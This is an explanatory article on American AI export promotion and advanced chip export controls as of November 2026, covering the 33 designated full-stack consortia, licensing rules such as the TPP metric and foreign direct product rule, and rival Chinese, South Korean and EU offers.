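# AI technology export programmes and advanced chip export controls

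## What an AI stack is and why chips are the layer governments control

AI export programmes are government schemes that help a country's companies sell AI systems abroad. Chip export controls are laws that restrict where the processors behind those systems may go. The United States runs both, and it acted on both in the same week of November 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies whose AI packages American diplomats will offer to foreign buyers, as Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) (SI is the US government's current term for AI). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security also issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which among other things requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. None of the five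 is under a US arms embargo, but the department cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there might end up with a buyer, or in a place, that the rules forbid.

### The layers of the stack

An AI stack is everything needed to run AI: chips and servers, data centres and cloud, data, models, security and applications. To get onto the American list, a group of companies had to offer a full-stack package, one that covers every layer. Salesforce, a business-software company, leads one of the 33 groups. Suppose a foreign tax authority buys that group's package and runs it in a data centre.

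The racks of that data centre hold accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Nvidia and AMD design most of those on the open market, while Google and Amazon design others for their own clouds. None of the four owns a factory for these chips, so TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the fast memory beside each one. A server company then mounts the finished accelerators, typically eight to a machine. The building, power supply and cooling are ordinary heavy construction, most of which a local developer can do.

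The rest is software. Salesforce's package runs on Hyperforce, the company's cloud architecture, which uses American infrastructure. Informatica's products handle data governance, including who may see which taxpayer's records. The models are Salesforce's own xGen series and others from outside companies. Agentforce, the top layer, is the platform through which the authority's staff would use AI agents.

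The tax authority could replace some of these layers far more easily than others. Agentforce already accepts outside models, so changing the model mostly takes contracts and testing. Moving to another cloud is slower, because data and access rules have to move too. Accelerators are the hardest to change. Programmers tune AI software to one maker's tools (for Nvidia, a system called CUDA), so switching to Huawei's Ascend chips, for example, would require new servers and reworked code. The layers can still come from different suppliers, so a seller who wins one layer does not automatically win the others. A country can run a Chinese model on American chips, or an American application in a data centre it owns.

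### Why governments reach for the chips

An accelerator is a physical object that someone has to make, pack and carry across a border. Each step creates paperwork and involves a company that a government can fine.

The supply chain is also very narrow. Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can make leading-edge processors, and TSMC makes the accelerators for all four designers named above. These manufacturers rely on a few toolmakers. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip. Two more American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, sell much of the software used to design chips. Authority over these American suppliers gives the US government some control even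 over chips that never enter the United States.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are files rather than physical goods. Once a developer posts them for download, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and customs officers have no later shipment to stop. The United States has tried to control only weights that companies keep private. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the worldwide licensing rule of January 2025 known as the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. The government never enforced the rule and has now rescinded it.

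Downloaded model weights still need hardware to run. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of accelerators, and training its successor takes many more, so limiting chips also limits what people can do with a model that no government can recall. This is the main argument for controlling chips, but it leaves a gap because a customer can rent an accelerator in another country over a network without the chip crossing a border. US policy documents call this remote access, and the November 2026 rule attempts to close the gap.

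### The law and its vocabulary

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the US government to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out the detailed rules. Shipping an accelerator from California to Malaysia is an export. If the Malaysian buyer ships it on to Vietnam, that is a re-export. If the buyer sells it to another firm in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. US controls therefore continue to apply to the chip after the first sale, in principle for as long as it exists.

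An export licence is government permission for a particular transaction. Whether a transaction needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what. A licence exception lets the exporter proceed without a licence if the transaction meets set conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that gave the chip controls their present shape, created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. It was available for less powerful data-centre chips and for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards.

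Exports that require a licence can go ahead if officials approve them. How often they do depends on the review policy, which is the stance officials start from when they read an application. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for advanced chips bound for arms-embargoed countries and a presumption of approval for most other destinations that needed a licence. Case-by-case review falls between the two. In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved some exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that include independent testing of the chips in the United States. It covered Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The licence requirement did not change, but officials expected about 100 more applications a year because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

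The arms-embargoed countries form Country Group D:5 in the regulations. The list has more than 20 members, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The chip rules treat Macau in the same way. They also cover buyers elsewhere whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, is based in one of these places, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese wherever it takes delivery. The January 2026 change applied only to chips going to China and Macau themselves. As a result, a Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s going to a data centre in Shanghai, but still faces a presumption of denial for the same chips in Malaysia.

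All this would matter much less if it applied only to goods leaving American ports, since most accelerators start life in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends it to chips made abroad with US technology. Take an accelerator that a British firm designs, a Taiwanese factory makes and a Chinese company wants to buy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, in the text of November 2024, the chip falls under American law if three things are true:

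1. It is on the list of advanced computing items.
2. It is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. One "major component" of the plant is enough, and that means any equipment essential to production, testing machines included.
3. The seller has "knowledge" that the chip is going to a country on one of several US lists, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

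The second condition matters most, because a factory could escape it only by removing every essential machine that derives from the specified American technology, and no leading factory outside China has tried. The third is weaker. In US export law "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot simply ignore warning signs, but a buyer who hides the real destination well enough can still defeat the condition.

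### Measuring a chip

Officials also need a way to say which chips are advanced, and one that does not depend on brand names. Their main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the step that AI models repeat most. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If the chip has several processing units, their values are added together.

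Multiplying by bit length puts arithmetic at different precisions on one scale. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does a chip that does 300 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers. If a chip supports several precisions, its TPP is the highest result.

The H200 makes a good worked example. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the peak rate by skipping zeros in the data. The rule accepts only the rate without sparsity, so the figure halves to 1,979, and

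$$\text{TPP} = 1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$$

That is more than three times 4,800, the level at which the 2023 rule controls a chip based on TPP alone. It is below 21,000, the ceiling the January 2026 rule set for case-by-case review of sales to China.

If the limit applied only to TPP, a designer could stay under it by making smaller chips and leaving the buyer to connect more of them. The 2023 rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the most restricted class if its density is 5.92 or more, meaning an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. A second class, with lighter restrictions, covers chips that fall somewhat short on one or both measures.

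TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic speed, but a chip running a model to answer users' questions often spends its time waiting for data from memory. The January 2026 rule therefore also capped the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory, at 6,500 gigabytes a second.

### From 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began the controls in October 2022 by restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. It restricted chips based on both their computing power and the speed of the links between them, and Nvidia soon designed versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 the government dropped link speed as a criterion, introduced TPP and performance density in their present form, and extended the licence requirement to several dozen more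 countries and to companies anywhere with Chinese parents. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators use, along with more chipmaking equipment and new foreign direct product rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended chip licensing worldwide, but the new administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

### Two offices in one department

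The Commerce Department both promotes and restricts AI exports, through different offices. The International Trade Administration (ITA) helps American companies sell abroad. The department's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits ITA's Advocacy Center, which lobbies foreign governments on behalf of American bidders, with $383 billion in deals since January 2025. That is more than five times the total for the same stretch of the Biden administration. The figure covers deals the government supported, some of which the companies would surely have won anyway. ITA also runs the American AI export programme, and its *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new centre that is to be the main national gateway for such exports.

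The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export controls, decides on licences and pursues violators, but other parts of the government sometimes write the rules it issues. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release.

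The two jobs overlap in licensing, because one of the benefits ITA advertises for chosen packages is a faster export control review, which BIS has to perform. ITA's diplomats may help a consortium negotiate with a buyer in Malaysia, but if the chips are going to a Malaysian-owned data centre, the consortium will still need a BIS licence before they can ship.

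## How the American AI export programme works

President Trump created the programme on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), the text of the order, sets goals well beyond selling more chips. It aims to "preserve and extend American leadership in AI" and to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", mostly China in this market. It also aims for worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models".

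An export can serve one of these goals but not another. A government that buys an American application and runs it on Huawei servers adds to American exports but still depends on China for its hardware. Officials have since described the programme's purpose in more commercial terms. When the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced its call for proposals in March, William Kimmitt, the under secretary who heads ITA, said American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". He also wanted to "position America's AI innovators and workers to win globally".

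### From the order to the first list

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme. In October 2025 ITA published a request for information in the Federal Register (2025), with 28 questions for companies, possible buyers and anyone else interested. It received 238 comments. Several questions covered matters the order had left open, such as whether foreign companies could join and whether the programme should help American companies that sell only part of a stack. ITA also raised the idea of a "trusted partner" scheme to certify foreign countries or companies.

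The call for proposals, published in the Federal Register (2026), ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026, the longest window the order allowed. Commerce invited only "pre-set" consortia, meaning standing teams that offer a complete stack and do not need a buyer when they apply. Foreign companies could join under certain conditions. Teams built around a single deal would have to wait for a later phase. The call did not include the trusted-partner scheme.

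Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Commerce had intended to check each one for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within another 60 calendar days. On that timetable, a complete proposal filed on the last day would have had an answer by about 20 September. Commerce announced the first 33 packages, 42% of the applications, on 16 November, about eight weeks later than that. Such a delay is ordinary for a new government programme, though speed is much of what this one offers. Commerce did not necessarily refuse the other 45, since Stan describes the 33 as a first group. Unsuccessful applicants may revise their proposals and try again.

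The American AI Exports Program became the American SI Exports Program while officials were still reviewing applications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agencies now had to write "super intelligence", or SI, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. By 2 October, the International Trade Administration had also retitled its page for the National AI Center, which receives proposals, as the National SI Center. In technical writing, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but the official term also covers the business software in Salesforce's package.

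### What a package had to contain

The U.S. Department of Commerce divided the stack into five layers and required a product or service in each. Its *AI Consortia* describes these layers for applicants, and the call attached conditions to the layers. Several conditions refer to "countries of concern", a list in American law that includes China.

| Layer | What it covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
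| 1. Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking, data centres, cloud services | A presumption in the package's favour if US content is at least 51% by value |
| 2. Data | Tools that collect, clean, label and prepare data | No supplier based in a country of concern or under its majority control |
| 3. Models | Large general models or specialised ones | Owner at least 51% American, with an exception for some open-weight models |
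| 4. Security | Protection for the models, data and infrastructure | Same as for data |
| 5. Applications | Products for a particular use, such as healthcare or government administration | Same as for data |

If a consortium shows through "reasonable efforts" that its hardware has at least 51% US content, officials presume that it meets the US-content part of their test. They may still reject the package on other grounds, and they may accept one below 51%. The call is not entirely consistent, because it also lists the hardware test as a requirement with case-by-case exceptions, so a consortium at 45% would have had good reason to fear rejection.

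US content means the share of value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and related services. The test applies to the hardware layer as a whole:

$$\text{US content} = \frac{\sum_i v_i s_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

where *v* is the value of each item and *s* is the American share of that value. Take an invented package with $100 million of hardware. It includes $60 million of accelerators with 30% US content, $20 million of servers and networking equipment with 70%, and $20 million of other equipment with 95%. Then

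$$\frac{60 \times 0.30 + 20 \times 0.70 + 20 \times 0.95}{100} = 51\%$$

If the accelerators had only 20% US content, the total would drop to 45%. Accelerators are usually the largest cost in an AI data centre, and most are made in Taiwan, so a package's score depends heavily on how much of their price counts as American. The definition refers to manufacturing, so it is unclear how much design work in California counts towards a chip's US content.

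Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that holds the rights to an AI model, and no country of concern may control it. Commerce relaxed this rule for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A consortium may use a foreign open-weight model if a qualifying American company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. A package could therefore use a French open-weight model but not a Chinese one, because Commerce excluded open-weight models by developers from countries of concern.

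Companies from countries of concern also cannot take part as members, subcontractors or local partners. But applicants had to disclose any hardware-layer products from such companies, which suggests officials might tolerate an occasional Chinese-made component.

### Who may lead and who may join

Each consortium needs an "anchor member", which files the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, no foreign ultimate parent and experience of selling abroad. The American subsidiary of a Japanese electronics group could therefore join a consortium, but not as its anchor.

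The largest supplier by value in each layer must also be a member. The U.S. Department of Commerce set no minimum or maximum number of members and required no particular legal structure. One company can cover several layers or belong to several consortia. The department says in its *FAQs* that it expects agreements among the members and encourages the anchor to describe them or supply other evidence.

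Foreign companies may join, and in exceptional cases one may be the largest hardware supplier or provide the models. Commerce calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise" and allows the status only in packages for the company's home country. A French developer that did not meet the American ownership test could use the status to supply the model for a package for France, but not for Morocco. This lets a government buy an American package while keeping a domestic company in a central role. The status is separate from a reported plan, which Stan mentions, to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as American "AI national champions".

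### How officials judged the proposals

Commerce made each decision as a "national interest determination", in consultation with the Departments of State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy and the White House science office. Officials considered whether the proposal followed the programme's rules, how far it could advance the order's goals, what security risks it carried and whether its cybersecurity met American or comparable standards. They used no scoring formula and could weigh these points differently for each proposal or market.

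Applicants also had to name at least one target country or regional bloc and identify their foreign competitors there. They did not need a buyer but could submit letters of intent. Commerce indicated that the strongest cases would involve proven demand and a customer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, where US government help could sway the choice. A package for a country considering Huawei would therefore generally have a better case than one for a country that had already decided on Nvidia. Officials could still approve a package for any foreign market.

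According to the FAQs, a consortium could be refused if, for example, it cannot confirm that it meets the ownership rules, or if people associated with a member are under criminal investigation over export controls.

The programme had no cap on the number of packages, and Commerce committed to designating every proposal it found to be in the national interest. Designation therefore works more like accreditation than a prize. A foreign buyer learns that American officials have looked at a package's ownership and security, but not whether it is better or cheaper than the other 32.

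### What designation gives

A designated package goes on a public menu that American officials show to foreign governments and companies. The consortium may also get introductions to foreign officials, government advocacy for particular deals and a place at programme events. Its licence applications and requests for federal finance get priority. Commerce promised "one or more" of these benefits, and only when officials judge them to be in the US interest.

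A consortium must still comply with export controls. The licence requirements that the Bureau of Industry and Security added in November also apply to packages on the menu, and the bureau can refuse an application.

Priority review could still save time. Applicants had to identify in their proposals the items, destinations, uses and technical features that might fall under export controls, and to describe their compliance programmes, so officials can do some of the work before a licence application arrives. But if a standing package has no buyer yet, they cannot check the buyer's identity and ownership, which are central to a chip licence.

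Suppose an American commercial diplomat shows the menu to a foreign tax authority, which likes one of the packages. The authority then negotiates with the consortium and may drop layers it does not need. If the deal includes controlled accelerators, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence to ship them. If the authority wants credit, ITA passes the request to a federal lender. BIS and the lender decide separately, so either could approve its part of the deal while the other refuses.

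Designation does not guarantee that the government will advocate for a consortium, and officials may back another designated consortium, or an American company outside the programme, for the same contract. Commerce's existing export services, including the Advocacy Center, remain open to companies that never applied to the programme.

### Who lends and insures

Under the order, finance for the programme goes through the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of agencies chaired by the Secretary of State. The group coordinates existing lenders, and the programme has no bank of its own. *Promoting the Stack*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists the agencies expected to support the deals under the administration's AI Action Plan, including the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Trade and Development Agency.

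The Export-Import Bank can lend directly to a foreign buyer of American goods or guarantee a commercial bank's loan to that buyer. By law it needs a reasonable assurance of repayment, and on longer loans the buyer normally pays at least 15% of the contract up front. The Development Finance Corporation, which works mainly in developing countries, can take a share in a project, lend alongside private investors or guarantee credit. It also sells political risk insurance, which covers losses from events such as war or expropriation. The Trade and Development Agency supports projects at an earlier stage, through technical assistance and feasibility studies. It might pay for a study of whether a country's power grid could support a data centre, but not for the data centre itself.

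The order promised selected packages "priority access" to these tools within existing law and budgets, but it added no money. By the time of the call, the offer had become "priority routing for available Federal financing referrals", subject to each agency's own underwriting standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Accelerating American AI across the world* similarly offers only to "help route and expedite financing requests to the right agencies". A consortium can therefore plan on a quick referral, but it may not get a loan.

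The Export-Import Bank could still make a large difference if it lends on the scale the administration intends. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* described a plan for billions of dollars in financing, with the Asia-Pacific region and the Gulf as the likely markets. The bank's materials had not yet named any customers, so the plan did not show what terms a real buyer would get.

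### The first 33 packages and Salesforce's offer

The 33 packages probably overlap a good deal. Each needs a hardware layer, only a few American companies design leading accelerators, and a supplier can join any number of consortia. A foreign buyer may therefore find the same chips and clouds in many of the packages, with different applications.

Salesforce's package shows how a software company could meet the full-stack requirement. Commerce counts cloud services as part of the hardware layer, so Salesforce could offer its Hyperforce cloud for that layer without selling data centres. Salesforce also owns Informatica, which supplies the data layer. Together the two companies provide something in at least four of the five layers, so the consortium looks much like one company's product range with some partners added.

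A buyer of this package might never own an accelerator. If the tax authority rents computing in an existing data centre, the deal may not require any new chip shipment. If it wants the system on its own premises, someone has to export the hardware, which may require a licence.

Kendall Collins, who runs Salesforce's government cloud business, Missionforce, leads the bid. The company already supports government work in more than 30 countries and supplies all 15 US Cabinet departments, according to Stan. It hardly needed the programme to enter the market, though an American diplomat's introduction could still help it win over a ministry that was leaning towards another supplier.

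### Single deals without the full stack

Commerce set 30 November as the opening date for applications to the on-demand phase. An on-demand consortium forms to pursue one identified export opportunity and must supply only the layers needed for that deal.

| | Standing package | On-demand consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A product range for one or more markets | A specific export opportunity |
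| Layers | All five | Only those the deal requires |
| Buyer at the time of application | Not required | Part of the identified opportunity |
| Role in the programme | On the menu for repeated use | Support for a single deal |
| Applications | 1 April to 30 June 2026 | From 30 November 2026 |

The two routes suit different sales. A diplomat visiting a country with little AI infrastructure can use a menu of complete systems. A bank that already has a data centre may want only a model and security software, while a data-centre developer may want only accelerators. Under the first phase, the developer's supplier would have had to find partners for four layers that the customer did not plan to buy. Even in the first call, Commerce acknowledged part of this problem by allowing an individual sale to use only some of a package's layers.

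The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had urged Commerce to encourage a wider range of package sizes. It argued that offering only data-centre-scale packages would exclude many important customers. Some developing countries need something smaller, or have not yet worked out what they want from AI, and IFP warned that Chinese competitors could gain a foothold there.

Commerce announced its plans for on-demand consortia in the April notice, before it had designated any packages, so the timing does not suggest that the on-demand phase was a response to weak foreign demand for the full stack. The design shows that officials expected some customers to buy the stack in pieces, but they had no sales from the programme on which to base this. The on-demand applications should give better evidence of demand, because each will show which layers a particular buyer wanted.

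Smaller deals should be easier to sell, but they may do less for the order's second goal. If a ministry buys American accelerators through the on-demand phase and then installs a Chinese model and security system, the United States gains an export, but the ministry still depends on China for much of its stack. Officials could try to prevent this by attaching conditions to the rest of the system, but they would risk losing the flexibility that made the smaller deal attractive.

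## How China and other countries promote their own AI exports

Chinese companies sell products in every layer of the AI stack. Chinese ministries publish plans and train foreign officials, state banks lend to some foreign buyers, and companies such as Huawei negotiate their own sales, but the government has no programme quite like the American one.

### China's plans for AI abroad

The main Chinese policy text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Most of its 13 points concern governance, but a few bear on exports. The government wants to build data centres and computing power faster, with help for the "Global South" (roughly, developing countries). It also wants cross-border open-source communities, joint laboratories, training, and "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry". These events are the closest to what the US International Trade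 Administration (ITA) does for American companies. The plan has no budget, no list of suppliers and no way for companies or buyers to apply.

The National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other departments issued a second plan in July 2026. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reports that it covers eight areas, including computing power, open-source AI and training. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) adds that China will set up international platforms for industrial cooperation.

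The day before, China had founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 28 other countries. *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (Trivium China, 2026) calls the July plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". Membership reached 38 within about a month, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's pitch to members is "digital sovereignty", meaning each country may choose its own technology. Meanwhile, US officials were drafting a letter to tell 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. Two founding members, Indonesia and Brazil, are among the five countries that came under US chip licensing in November, officially because of diversion.

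The Chinese state's contribution is modest so far. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Huawei plans to train six times as many people in three years in Malaysia alone, according to Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026). It also intends to develop 200 local AI partners there, who would presumably build on Huawei's cloud.

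### State loans and company sales

The Digital Silk Road is the digital part of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Officials apply the name to telecoms networks, cables and data centres, including some that Chinese companies sold without state money. A loan from a state bank is therefore a better sign of state support than the name. In 2021, for example, Senegal opened a national data centre equipped by Huawei and partly funded by a Chinese loan.

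The Export-Import Bank of China normally expects borrowers on concessional terms to hire a Chinese contractor and make at least half their purchases from China. China has not joined the OECD agreement that sets the 15% up-front payment on American export credit, so it can offer easier terms.

Huawei's recent efforts to sell Ascend accelerators look more like ordinary business. The head of its Latin American cloud business told a reporter that the company might deploy the chips in the region (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). On 30 November, Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China, two months after the domestic launch (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure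 within 10 minutes.

Huawei and several other Chinese companies have also built a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) Ascend cluster in southern China for foreign customers, according to *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), published by the Russian site ServerNews. Customers buy computing power from accelerators that stay in China, so Huawei doesn't have to ship scarce chips to each buyer. But a government that wants to keep its data at home would find this arrangement hard to accept.

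### Models that anyone can download

Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models. The companies decide this for themselves, partly to win users who may later pay for their cloud services, but the state encourages it. The State Council, China's cabinet, backed open-source AI in its 2025 *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* of the "AI+" initiative, and suggested that universities count open-source work towards students' credits. State media present the models as help for poorer countries. Feng and Zhang (2026), in *WAIC highlights China's practical AI solutions, growing role in Global South cooperation*, quote visitors to Shanghai who found Chinese AI "accessible, affordable and applicable".

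A ministry in another country that downloads an open-weight Chinese model pays the developer nothing and needs no Chinese hardware. It has to accept the licence terms, which are often very loose, and pay for the computing. That computing may well run on Nvidia chips, so China's most widely available AI export can add to American chip sales.

### Malaysia's sovereign AI project

Malaysia is the best-documented case of a government considering a large purchase of Ascend chips. The government is the buyer, and state-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. The system is meant to keep government data, some of it classified, inside the country.

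The Malaysian government set aside 2 billion ringgit (about $480 million), a sum that Сизов (2026) links to the country's 2026 budget in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*. A person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg, whose report Сизов translated, that the government saw the choice of chips as purely commercial.

Stan (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that by September Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C, but had not decided on the number of chips or signed anything. Nor had it settled on a full Chinese stack. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's government was encouraging local telecoms companies to offer broader AI systems with foreign partners, which left room for models from several countries. In May 2025 a deputy minister had announced a national system with Huawei's chips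 and a DeepSeek model, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later.

In late October 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called Anwar to ask for an American role. Malaysia now plans two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026) reports that the United States offered $50 million towards the second system and that Rubio proposed a consortium of IBM, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. Malaysian officials were unhappy with the request but decided to accept it. They still have to work out how the two systems will operate together and which will hold which data.

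The $50 million is only about a tenth of the original budget, so Malaysia will probably pay for most of the duplication. But the American side had another advantage to offer, since US chip export restrictions will not affect the system it is backing, according to 凤凰网, even though Malaysia is on the November list.

### Huawei's bid in Egypt

Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, reports that Huawei offered the Egyptian government 1,408 of its Ascend 950-series chips for training models. Another 600 chips, either the same kind or the older 910B, would run finished models in two further clusters. Huawei proposed to build everything in 12 months. Together, the 2,008 chips would do roughly the work of a few hundred of Nvidia's best, which is tiny for a large data centre but may be enough for one government.

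The opinion article *US-China AI Rivalry Escalates in Egypt* (2026) describes the centres as intended for military, security and surveillance use. It names iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under US sanctions, as Huawei's partner. This claim needs better confirmation. If the claim is right, Huawei was offering applications as well as machines, which is close to a full-stack package.

The State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Two weeks later, Egypt announced plans for a $1 billion data centre with Nvidia technology, the Cyprus News Agency (ΚΥΠΕ) reported in *Η Αίγυπτος θα κατασκευάσει κέντρο δεδομένων ΤΝ αξίας $1 δις* (2026). The 200-megawatt centre would be far larger than the system Huawei had offered, so the announcement does not settle who wins the government tender.

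### American and Chinese limits on the Chinese offer

A buyer of Ascend chips may run into American law even if no American company has any part in the sale. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance on Chinese accelerators, including the 910C. The argument has three steps:

1. Huawei's chips were probably designed with US software or made with US equipment, so the foreign direct product rule covers them.
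2. Someone therefore probably needed a US licence to make or supply them, and did not have one.
3. Under a rule called General Prohibition 10, nobody may knowingly buy, use, finance or service an item involved in such a violation.

The third step could apply to a foreign ministry, its contractor or a bank that finances the purchase. The United States would struggle to fine a foreign government, but it could cut a company like Telekom Malaysia off from American technology. Stan notes that no government has yet openly defied the warning. The guidance names particular chips, but the same reasoning would apply to the Ascend 950 if Huawei or its manufacturer relied on American tools.

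Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. This gives Huawei a protected home market and gives Chinese developers a strong reason to make their models run well on its Ascend chips, which makes the chips and models easier to sell together abroad. But domestic customers also compete with foreign ones for a limited supply of chips. According to Stan, Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia only its second-best chip in 2025 because it could not make enough of the 910C.

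Limited supply seems to have held back Ascend exports more than Chinese law has, but that could change. China's Export Control Law lets the government restrict exports of sensitive technology, and TechNode reported that the government introduced controls on certain robots around the start of December. A country that buys Chinese chips to avoid American licensing could later face Chinese licensing requirements.

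### South Korea's full-stack plan

South Korea most clearly aims to copy the full-stack model. In March 2026 its government was preparing a "Korean-style AI full-stack export strategy", according to Financial News (2026). In April ministers approved a plan to turn seven overseas IT support centres into AI hubs that help Korean companies enter foreign markets, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Paik Kang-hoon Presides Over the 8th Science and Technology* (2026).

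South Korea has suppliers for most of the AI stack. Officials met 13 companies they regard as full-stack suppliers, including Naver Cloud, the model developer LG AI Research and the chip designer Furiosa, according to Asia Business Daily's *MSIT Launches Government-wide AX...Hosts Public-Private Cooperation Meeting*. The science ministry is also supporting eight consortia that will test Korean AI chips in six countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia and New Zealand, Digital Today reports. The trials should give the companies reference customers, which new chipmakers badly need. Foreign buyers would presumably pay for any larger deployments.

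The ministry's domestic plans also depend on "securing advanced graphics processing units", as Asia Business Daily puts it, which in practice mostly means buying from Nvidia. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government and Korean companies.

### The European Union's offer

The European Commission set out plans for an EU Tech Business Offer in *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025). The offer combines public and private investment in partner countries' digital systems. It includes secure networks, cybersecurity, digital public services and "AI factories", which are computing centres with support for companies and researchers. Some of the money would come through Global Gateway, the EU's overseas investment programme, and the European development banks.

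The European plan is less developed than the American programme. The Commission described kinds of project but not ready-made packages with named suppliers. It wants partners to choose "trusted" suppliers, a term that European officials have often used to keep Huawei out of telecoms networks. Europe has model developers, such as Mistral in France, but no large maker of data-centre accelerators. Its AI factories run mainly on Nvidia and AMD chips, and any AI factories it exported probably would too.

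| Offer | Product | Source of money | What the buyer accepts | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei systems | Chips, cloud and training | Buyer's budget, sometimes a Chinese state loan | Risk under US law; Chinese contractors if a state bank lends | Huawei Ascend |
| Chinese open-weight models | Free downloads | Buyer pays for computing | The developer's licence terms | Whatever the buyer has |
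| South Korea | Chips, cloud, models and applications | Korean state support for trials, then the buyer | US licence conditions on many systems | Korean or Nvidia |
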